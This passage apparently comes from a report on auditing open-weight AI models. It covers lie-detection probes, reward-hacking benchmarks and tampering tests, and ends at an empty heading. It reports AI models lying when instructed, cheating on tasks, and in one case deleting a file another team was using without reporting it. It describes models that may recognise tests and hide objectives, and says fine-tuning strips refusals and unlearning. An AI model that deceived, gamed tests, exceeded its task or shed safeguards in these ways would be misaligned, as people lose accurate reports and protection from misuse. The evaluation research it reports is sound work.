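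The purpose was to find how much of one resource could replace another. If a probe that uses many queries and no hidden layers does as well as one that uses few queries and several hidden layers, a company that wants to keep its model's internals secret could offer the auditor more queries instead. The results differed greatly between tasks.

### Fairness depends mostly on the number of queries

One task was to measure the fairness of classifiers that answer yes or no, as a bank might with loan applications. The fairness gap is the difference between the shares of yes answers that two groups receive. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, pushing some toward large gaps and others toward small ones. The probe estimated each gap using between 4 and 100 queries, split evenly between the two groups.

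Access cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, or one to three percentage points of the gap. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's answers, so an auditor who has enough of them gains little from looking at how the model produced them.

These classifiers had only five inputs and 865 weights each, so the exact figures may not apply to a foundation model. But basic statistics show why the number of queries matters for a model of any size.

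Suppose an auditor tests a model that shortlists job applicants. The auditor submits n applicants from each of two groups, and the model accepts 30 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other. The measured gap is 10 percentage points, but different applicants would have given a somewhat different result. The standard error says how much such estimates typically vary:

standard error = √(0.3 × 0.7/n + 0.2 × 0.8/n) = √(0.37/n)

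A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap.

| Applicants per group | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.086 | −7 to 27 points | There may be a large gap, no gap, or a gap in the other direction |
| 200 | 0.043 | 2 to 18 points | There is a gap, but it could be slight or severe |
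| 1,000 | 0.019 | 6 to 14 points | The gap is above a limit of 5 points, but may or may not be above 10 |

With 50 applicants per group, the auditor can't report whether the model is fair. If the true gap is 10 points, the auditor needs about 290 applicants per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The number needed also depends on the largest acceptable gap. A thousand applicants per group are enough if that limit is 5 points, but not if it is 10.

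Halving the standard error takes four times as many applicants, and seeing the model's activations does not change that. Open weights help because an auditor who runs the model can submit thousands of applications without paying for each request or hitting the developer's usage limits. The auditor still has to find or write thousands of realistic applications, which may cost more than running the model.

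A small gap also does not prove that the model reasons fairly. Casper and colleagues point out that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even if its reasoning is biased. An auditor who wants to know why a gap exists, or whether it would reappear with different applicants, has more reason to examine the model's internal workings.

### Falsified answers are invisible in the output

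An auditor who sends queries to a company's server has to trust the answers that come back. Goyal and colleagues tested whether a probe could catch a developer who runs a different input through the model and reports that answer instead. They used 1,500 tiny classifiers of the same size. For each query, they chose a substitute input that reversed the model's answer but left its confidence about the same, to make the deception hard to spot.

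The detection score is AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With only the yes or no answers, the score stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the probe's size or how many queries it had.

On average, access to the classifier's raw output score added 0.08, access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input added 0.05, while access to the middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it still carries information about the input that later layers have lost. More queries helped, up to about 100 per classifier, but a larger probe rarely did.

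These gains raise the average score, which is taken over all probes including those with very little data, to only about 0.69. The result also depends on how careful the cheating developer is. When the researchers simply used the nearest input with the opposite answer, the model's confidence was so low that the raw output score was enough for almost perfect detection.

Published weights mostly remove this problem. An auditor who runs the model can make sure it receives the right input and compare its answers with those from the developer's own service. An auditor who can't afford the hardware and rents access from a hosting company has to trust the host.

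### Detectors for lies work on the lies they have seen

The third task used real language models, all with open weights: Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The recorded conversations came from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. In the conversations used for training, a user asks whether a statement is true, and the model has a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. Llama, for instance, correctly identified Bishkek as a city when told to be truthful, and called it a type of Kyrgyz cuisine when told to deceive. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

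A single hidden layer, the one nearest the output, raised the average AUROC by 0.13. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer and 100 conversations, the probe scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers. With the layer and 3,000 conversations, it scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

Using only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so hidden layers could add much more on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model on which extra conversations could make up for a lack of access to those layers. A rule that gives auditors just enough access to one model may therefore give them too little access to another.

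The probe did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in its training data. With full access and the most data, it averaged 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on new ones. The new lies came from three situations:

- A user announces a harmful purpose and asks whether the model knows the answer to a dangerous question, and the model denies knowing it.
- A user with a harmful purpose asks for the answer to a multiple-choice question, and the model picks a different option from the one it picks under neutral conditions.
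- The model describes its own character as the opposite of how it normally does.

The probe did best on the false self-descriptions, scoring 0.81 on Llama. On the multiple-choice lies, it scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. More training data lowered the average score on new kinds of lies whenever the probe had access to hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe may partly have learned to detect traces of the instruction to deceive. That would explain why it did better on false self-descriptions, which can also follow an instruction to lie.

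An auditor who reported only the 0.99 would badly mislead readers. People worry most about models that deceive without being told to, and nobody has a reliable set of examples of such deception for training a detector. Until a detector works on kinds of lies it has not seen, an auditor can use it to flag suspicious replies for closer study but should not certify a model as honest because the detector flags nothing.

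Goyal and colleagues tested what an auditor gains from activations but not from gradients, fine-tuning or training data, so their experiment provides little evidence about the value of the full weights. The small gains from deeper layers are therefore not evidence against the kind of white-box access that Casper and colleagues want. The scores also measure only how these particular probes performed, and another method might do better with the same access. Still, the results are evidence against the claim that more access always improves an audit.

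### The search for a hidden objective

Goyal and colleagues also cite a 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues, in which four teams examined a language model with a hidden objective. The three teams that had the weights and training data uncovered the objective, but the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

This supports the view that replies are not enough, because a model's ordinary answers might not reveal a hidden objective. But the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show that the weights alone would have been enough. Most auditors of open-weight models have the weights but not the training data, and no team in the game was in that position. A game that included a team with only the weights would be more useful to them.

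Other evidence on deception is less favorable to white-box methods. Goyal and colleagues cite a comparison in which deception detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than those that used its outputs.

### What tests of behavior reveal

Auditors can still learn a lot from a model's behavior. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026, with results from 17 safety benchmarks for open and closed models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, or cheating to complete an ordinary task. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models this way.

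*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

Cheating rates differ widely between models. Gray Swan lists rates of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, compared with 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. All four have closed weights, so a behavioral test can distinguish between models even when outsiders haven't seen their internals.

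According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the closed models Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 50.9 and 62.8 percent of runs. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst, but they cheated less than these two. Whitehead's report in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) that open models fared worst on the tracker is therefore not quite right for cheating. Whether a model's weights are open or closed does not by itself determine whether an agent cheats.

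Small differences in the ranking mean much less. The formula from the fairness example also applies to cheating rates. If the runs were independent, Gray Swan would need about 8,000 per model to show that GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent is really lower than GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1 percent. Repeated runs of the same scenario are not fully independent, so the number needed is probably higher. About a hundred runs of each model would be enough to distinguish Astra from Gemini 4 Neon.

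An auditor also can't tell from a cheating rate alone why a model scored well. Training may have removed its tendency to cheat, or the model may have recognized that it was being tested. The score would look the same in either case, but the model would behave very differently in use. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the scores more trustworthy in one way but prevents outsiders from repeating the exact test.

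Cheating can distort tests of ability too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations and warns that a model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the test. An auditor who records only whether the model succeeded could overestimate what it can do. An auditor can often check how the model reached its answer without access to the weights, but needs a record of the model's actions and someone to read it.

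With an open-weight model, the auditor can also compare activations from runs where the agent cheated with those from runs where it didn't. Judging by the lie-detection results, a probe trained on one sort of cheating may miss another.

### What open weights leave scarce

Computing power is one scarce resource. Goyal and colleagues found that compute mattered little for lie detection, but they were referring to the size of the probe, not the computing power needed to run the model under audit. They could run Mistral and Gemma on one graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. Llama and Qwen needed two, and Llama needed three for one set of conversations. Collecting the activations for the main lie-detection test took 2.4 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics card), and training and comparing all the probes took another 458.

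A university could afford that. The largest open-weight models need far more hardware, and fine-tuning a model usually takes more memory than running it, so the fewest people can do the tests that make the most use of open weights.

The necessary skill is harder to obtain. An auditor has to choose which attacks to try, distinguish real patterns in the activations from accidental ones, and recognize when a good score won't carry over to other cases. A careless team with full access to the weights could have trained the lie detector, tested it on lies like those in its training data, and reported near-perfect results. Casper and colleagues describe several white-box methods as unfinished research, including attacks on a model's activations and attempts to understand its computations thoroughly. Auditors do not yet have a standard tool that can identify a model's dangerous abilities from its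 weights.

Auditors also work better with the developer's documentation. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may have spent weeks or months refining its fine-tuning code and settings. An outsider who has to guess at them may fail to bring out a dangerous ability and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't have it. The developer's own test results would show which areas have had little attention, so the auditor could concentrate on those.

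A developer can publish a model's weights without documenting how it was trained. Casper and colleagues found that model cards for open-weight models often leave out basic facts that the weights don't record, such as how much harmful material the developer removed from the training data. Without that information, an auditor who finds that a model knows little about dangerous biology can't easily tell whether the filtering worked or the test was too weak.

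## Testing the versions of a model that others could make

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. OpenAI then trained a copy to comply with such requests and to do better at biology. The copy scored above 20 percent, the company's rough baseline for human experts. The original score measured the model's tendency to refuse, which anyone with the weights can change.

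Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report both results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of what other people could turn the model into. They point out that developers of earlier open models estimated possible harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found almost no guardrails in a pilot test of open-weight models that people had modified to stop refusing.

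### Worst-case capability

What an auditor would like to know is the model's worst-case capability, the highest score that any modification could reach within a given budget of data, compute and skill. If S(m) is the model's score after a modification m, and A(B) is the set of all modifications that the budget B allows, then

W(B) = the maximum of S(m) over every m in A(B)

One option is to leave the model unchanged, so the worst-case score is always at least as high as the released version's. A bigger budget only adds options, so it can raise the worst case but never lower it. A worst-case figure therefore means little unless the auditor also states the budget.

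Nobody can test every modification. Fine-tuning alone can vary in its data, length and many settings, and Casper and colleagues list other ways to change a model, such as deleting some of its weights, merging it with another model or compressing it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that testing only for fine-tuning gives an incomplete picture, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources.

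An auditor who tries a finite number of modifications therefore finds only a lower bound on W(B). If the best of twelve modified copies scores 55, someone with the same budget can reach 55, but a thirteenth modification might score 70.

The lower bound is probably a little too high, because test scores vary by chance and the auditor picked the highest of twelve. Retesting the highest-scoring copy on new questions corrects for this.

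### What tampering tests can bound

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether tampering tests could give an upper limit on anything. They studied 65 versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had gone through "unlearning", further training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone build a weapon. They measured this with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for the dangerous kind. Guessing gives a score of about 25 percent, and the original model scored 70 percent.

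The researchers then tried to recover the knowledge with eleven attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and six changed the model's weights or activations. These are the results for three of the eight unlearning methods, in percent:

| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
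| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

An auditor who only prompted the second model would have reported a score close to guessing, but brief fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge. TAR held up best, but the model it produced had trouble writing fluently. Every method that left the model useful failed within 16 training steps, or rounds of adjustments to the weights.

Two of the tampering attacks fine-tuned the models on biology texts. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. AISI also supplied a private prompt attack that most of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

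For these models, the fine-tuning score was usually a safe upper estimate of what prompt attacks could achieve. There were exceptions, such as the original Llama model, which had unlearned nothing. The best prompt attack on it reached 75 percent, while the best tampering attack reached 71 percent. All 65 versions came from one fairly small model, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. However, Che and colleagues found something similar when they tested nine versions for compliance with harmful requests.

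The estimate covers only prompt attacks, so it gives no upper bound on what a different fine-tuning run or another kind of tampering could bring out. It is therefore most useful for closed models, whose users can usually only send prompts. Users of an open-weight model can also change its weights, so an auditor's fine-tuning score is still only a lower bound on the worst case.

### How to design a tampering evaluation

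An auditor can still learn a lot from a lower bound, provided the test is a serious attempt to find the worst case. The work has five steps:

1. Choose the actor and the budget. The auditor states who might modify the model and how much data, computing power and expertise they have. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare this to the rating of safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and the rating promises nothing beyond that.
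2. Modify copies of the model. The auditor should try several kinds of modification and repeat each one, since the same procedure can fail once and succeed the next time. It helps to make one copy that merely stops refusing and another with extra training in the dangerous subject, because the difference between them shows how much ability the training added.
3. Measure each copy. The auditor tests for the dangerous capability and for ordinary skills, because a modification can damage a model so badly that its low score means nothing. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, measures the model throughout fine-tuning, which shows how quickly its safeguards give way.
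4. Compare the best copy with existing models, to estimate the marginal risk. Ideally the auditor modifies those models in the same way.
5. Compare the best copy with a risk threshold that someone fixed before the test.

Tse and colleagues want lower thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, and note that nobody has yet set out thresholds specifically for open weights.

### An example with invented scores

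Suppose the released version of a model scores 20 on a test of dangerous knowledge, and the best modified copy scores 55. The best open-weight model already available scores 50. The auditor set a threshold of 60 before testing.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. The rise from 20 to 55 is a gap of 35 points, unless some of it came from extra training in the subject. An auditor can conclude that the score of 20 does not show that the release is safe. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap grew with model size, so the mistake of relying on such a score would be most serious for the largest models.

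It is harder to conclude anything from the 5-point difference between the modified copy and the existing model. Both scores are lower bounds, so the true difference could be smaller or larger. If the auditor tested the existing model only as published, its worst case may be well above 50, and the new model might add nothing. Or a better modification of the new model might reach 65, and the release would add more than 5 points.

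The score of 55 also doesn't show that the model is below the threshold of 60, only that none of the modifications the auditor tried reached it. A score well above 60 would have been much more conclusive, because one successful modification proves that the model can cross the threshold.

Chance also affects the score. If the test has 200 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval around 55 runs from about 48 to 62, so even the copy that the auditor tested could be above the threshold. With 1,000 questions, the interval narrows to between 52 and 58, but adding questions doesn't show how the model would score after modifications that the auditor never tried.

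A developer can allow for those by acting before a model reaches the threshold. If the developer had decided in advance to withhold any model that scored 50 or more in a tampering evaluation, it would not release this one.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI followed most of this design in 2025, when it delayed gpt-oss for the extra testing. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could train gpt-oss further but not build a comparable model from scratch.

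The team made two kinds of modified copy of the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They trained the first kind to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving the model's general abilities. They trained the second kind to also be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI tracks a third danger, AI that improves itself, but left it out because the model was far below the level of concern.

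For comparison they tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI's closed model o3. The biology copy could browse the web, and the team blocked some sites so that it couldn't look up the answers. It took four main tests:

| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, which experts rarely write down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
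| ProtocolQA, on finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench, on explaining why experiments failed | Worse | Clearly better |

The modified model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. The nonprofit SecureBio ran four more tests. The modified model did about as well as o3 on average in these tests and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

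Extra training did little to improve the model's cybersecurity skills. The team trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test. Its score on that test rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it had hints. Removing refusals could not help, because the original model had never refused these tasks. It mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches.

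Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open-weight models, but would not substantially advance it. They did not modify the competing models, whose worst-case capability may therefore be higher than their scores suggest. The comparison may exaggerate gpt-oss's lead, which makes the conclusion about marginal risk more cautious.

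OpenAI calls a model's biological capability "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It had already judged o3 to be below that level, so a modified gpt-oss that scored below o3 was presumably below it too. But if the team missed a more effective modification, the true worst case is closer to the threshold than the study suggests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and their tools were simple, and that adding back the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out might help an attacker further. In the SecureBio results, the modified model was already level with o3, so even a slightly more effective modification could have scored above it.

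The study was one factor in OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The company also considers threat models and available safeguards. The cybersecurity results would no longer be a useful baseline, since GLM-5.3 was building working attacks by August 2026.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method before it ran the final experiments. One reviewer was METR, an AI evaluation organization, whose account (METR, 2025) describes a narrow assignment. OpenAI accepted recommendations only if they concerned catastrophic risk and it could carry them out within 14 business days. The reviewers saw a draft of the study, a description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier trial on a different model, o4-mini. OpenAI did not ask them whether it should release the weights.

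METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight, plus one partly addressed. Some of them improved the study. For example, METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. An earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI fixed it and retested every model. OpenAI also added training data on finding errors in protocols to give the modified model a fairer chance of doing well.

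OpenAI only partly addressed the recommendation to state clearly what would make a model "High". It said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not reveal the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore check that the modified model scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from the "High" threshold. If an audit is defined as a check against stated criteria, the disclosure of these thresholds is the main thing missing from the gpt-oss study.

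METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It says the approval process did not change its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft. METR also points out that the study's chosen budget did not cover actors with the money and expertise of, for example, a biology start-up. Such a company might retrain the model extensively for its own work and publish the result, which others could then misuse.

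### One model family in 37

Few developers have done even this much. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research institute RAND in May 2026, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed the evaluation of 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They proposed "proportional evaluation", which takes account of the particular risks of open weights, and assessed each family against four criteria, PE1 to PE4. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

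Paskov and colleagues observe that existing evaluation practices were designed largely for closed models. A developer that follows them may test how its model responds to prompts but not what a modified copy could do. Casper and colleagues found the same omission in the technical reports of most leading open-weight models. When they wrote, they knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release. Thinking Machines has since reported similar tests for Inkling, which came out three months after the period covered by the RAND review.

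Cost is probably part of the explanation, as few developers can spend as much as OpenAI assumed its attacker would. There is also no standard procedure. Researchers measure the effort of an attack in training steps, amount of text, computing power or human work, so one developer's result is hard to compare with another's. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that do well on whichever test they choose.

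### Why durability tests mislead

Some developers and researchers try to build durable safeguards, which people can't remove by modifying the weights, or can remove only with much more effort. If such safeguards worked, an auditor could rely more on the released model's behavior.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, one of the best-known attempts to build safeguards that withstand fine-tuning. The method first makes the model unlearn dangerous knowledge, then trains it further so that fine-tuning will not easily bring the knowledge back. Its developers tested it against 28 simulated adversaries and reported that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

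Qi and colleagues used the original code to repeat three of these attacks on the published model. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random choices made during training. The original study had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third recovered part of the knowledge, with the model scoring about 45 percent on WMDP-Bio. In the new runs, each attack raised the score above 60 percent at least once, close to the model's score before unlearning. Another safeguard, RepNoise, failed in a similar way. Its original tests had used no randomness, so repeating them would have produced the same favorable result every time.

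Repeating an attack makes an auditor less likely to miss a danger. If an attack succeeds in 30 percent of runs, an auditor who tries it once has a 70 percent chance of missing the danger, while one who tries it five times has a 17 percent chance (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17). An attacker can also keep trying until one run succeeds.

Qi and colleagues found several other ways in which a test can make a safeguard look stronger than it is:

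- Small changes to the training settings, or different software for the same attack, made the attacks on TAR much more reliable.
- An early version of TAR scored no better than guessing in the standard format. When the researchers put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45 percent, with no tampering at all.
- The original study reported the average result over its 28 adversaries. Of these, 20 used the same basic approach and the same data with different settings. An average says little about the worst case, because an attacker would use whatever works best.

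TAR's developers fixed the problem with the chat format in a later version, but that version became overly sensitive to harmless questions about biology. For both safeguards, fine-tuning on material without the forbidden content restored much of the lost ability. The model could not have learned the forbidden knowledge from that material, so it must still have been in the weights. An auditor can use the same kind of fine-tuning to test any claim that a model has forgotten something.

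Qi and colleagues accept that a safeguard that survives ordinary fine-tuning would still protect people who weaken a model by accident, and that one that makes attacks harder may also help. They ask developers to say exactly which modifications a safeguard resists and to claim nothing more. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best safeguards added after a model's main training withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps when other people attack them, although their creators often report resistance to far more.

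### Models that never learned the dangerous material

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their filter searched each document for terms associated with biological threats. The strictest version removed every document with at least two such terms, which was 8 to 9 percent of the total. In another version, they ran a small classifier on some of the flagged documents and kept those it labeled harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

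Someone who knows no biology can answer 46 percent of the questions on the WMDP-Bio test correctly by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a version in which the model judges each answer separately, so it can't compare the options.

The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary ones on general knowledge, but scored close to guessing on the version of the test with separate answers. They were also much harder to tamper with. After the team fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text, they still had substantially less of the unwanted knowledge than an unfiltered model. In the team's comparison, filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training.

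The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, a tiny fraction of the computing budget OpenAI assumed its attacker would have. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP tests and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce and dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need. The team attacked its own models, and says such tests give only a lower bound on the worst case.

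Filtering also doesn't always work. OpenAI cut some of gpt-oss's biology data roughly in half, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such cut. Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of the filter may matter a great deal. Filtering seems better at removing precise scientific knowledge than general tendencies such as writing abusive text, which a model can pick up without specialist documents.

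The clearest weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information it never learned if someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the models performed well. Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training, made it much harder for the models to use supplied information, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. Filtering can still be useful, because a person who can find the right document may need little help from the model. But because of this weakness, an auditor should test a filtered model with a search tool, with fine-tuning, and with both at once.

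## What the weights do not record about training and later copies

An auditor can't confirm from the weights alone that a developer filtered its training data. The weights don't include a list of the training documents, proof of how the developer trained the model, or a record of how its staff assessed the risks before publishing it. An auditor also can't learn from them what other people will do with the file later.

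### What a fully open model adds

Most auditors of open models start without a training record, since none of the sixteen notable releases that Mozilla checked came with its data recipe. The missing record matters for more than filtering, because some of a model's biases are hard or impossible to detect until someone examines the particular subject they affect (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026, *OPEN-1B*). Training data can also help auditors find hidden behavior, and every team that succeeded in the auditing game had access to it.

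A fully open model fills much of this gap. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents one such model, from Switzerland, and identifies the version of every dataset its developers used. All of the datasets are public, so an auditor can search them for benchmark questions that would inflate the model's scores, or for documents about pathogens.

A published dataset doesn't prove that the developer trained on that data alone. A dishonest developer could train on a few extra documents and leave them out of the dataset it publishes. Retraining the model from the recipe would not expose this, because even an honest recipe produces slightly different weights on different machines.

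The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result, and different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders. The discrepancies grow over billions of additions, so an auditor who gets different weights can't tell whether rounding or cheating caused the difference.

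### Replaying the training of OPEN-1B

The company Gensyn designed OPEN-1B, released in September 2026, to remove this ambiguity. Donaghy and colleagues at the company made every chip do the arithmetic in the same order and round in the same way, so an honest repetition of the training gives the same result down to the last bit. They published the training data, the code, a saved copy of the model from every hundredth training step, and a hash for each step. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from data, and changing any part of the data changes the code.

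An auditor checks a step as follows:

1. The auditor loads a saved copy of the model from the right point in training.
2. The software reconstructs the text the model saw at that step. Its order depends only on the list of data and a fixed starting number, and not on how many machines Gensyn used.
3. The auditor's computer repeats the work of Gensyn's 48 chips one after another, and combines the results in the original order.
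4. It adjusts the weights, calculates the hash and compares it with the published one.

Volunteers can check individual training steps on consumer graphics cards, ordinary processors and Apple computers. The whole run had 80,957 steps and took nearly 28 days on 48 Nvidia H100 chips, so a single chip would need more than two years to repeat it. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check different steps until they have covered them all.

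Replaying every training step matters because a few poisoned examples can plant a backdoor. If a developer put them all in a single step, only someone who replayed that step would notice. Volunteers who checked 1,000 steps at random would have about a 1.2 percent chance of including it. If the developer had spread the examples over 100 steps, the volunteers would have about a 71 percent chance of including at least one of those steps.

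Donaghy and colleagues say their method lets auditors detect backdoors that come from undisclosed data. It would not expose a backdoor that came from the published data, because a replay of that training would match perfectly. An auditor would still have to find the poisoned documents among 400 billion tokens of text. The replay also depends on Gensyn's proprietary software library, so auditors have to trust a tool owned by the developer they are checking. An independent version of the library would make the evidence stronger.

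OPEN-1B is far smaller than the models that worry people most. It has 1.61 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 250 times as many. Training with reproducible arithmetic was also roughly five times slower than with standard software. Partly for that reason, Gensyn trained on about a tenth as much text as the developers of a comparable open model, OLMo 2 1B, and OPEN-1B scores lower on benchmarks. Training should get somewhat faster, since Gensyn expects to eliminate nearly all of the roughly six seconds per step spent calculating hashes. But a company competing for the best model would still have to accept much slower training and publish all of its data. The audit also covers only pretraining, the long first phase, so a developer who turned such a model into a chatbot would need to record the later training in the same way.

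Cryptography may eventually let a developer prove claims about training while keeping the data secret. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could show that the training excluded a certain kind of document, for example, without revealing anything else. Casper and colleagues think such proofs currently require far too much computation for models with billions of weights and trillions of pieces of training data. Most of the research also covers only simple properties, such as whether particular data was included, and many safety techniques are hard to express in a form a computer can verify.

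### What the assurance levels require from a company

Even a perfect record of training would not show how the company handled risk. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence readers should have in an audit of a leading AI company. At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust, so the company has to give the auditor more access.

| Level | What the auditor does and needs | Status in January 2026 |
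|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mostly assesses particular systems | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted, and examines more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
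| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the audit's level and scope, the company may have to provide model internals, training details, records of how it uses its computing power, governance documents and staff interviews. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. They define frontier AI as anything no more than a year behind the state of the art, which includes the leading open-weight models. Their recommended baseline would therefore also apply to companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai.

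Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model's internals, which most outside evaluators of closed models do not see. The company keeps the rest of the list, along with any risk thresholds it has not published, such as OpenAI's for gpt-oss.

Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one component but wrong about the company's overall risk. A developer usually has many models, including research versions and versions for particular customers, and the published one may behave better than the others. The developer may also protect its public service well while leaving the weights of an unreleased model easy to steal. A large training run that the company never announced could matter more than anything it has published.

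An auditor also needs to know who wrote the safety documents, what incentives those people had, and who could have stopped the release. This information affects how far the auditor can trust everything else the developer provides. A third-party auditor with only the weights can still reach firm conclusions about the model, but should not present them as conclusions about the developer.

### One file and its checksum

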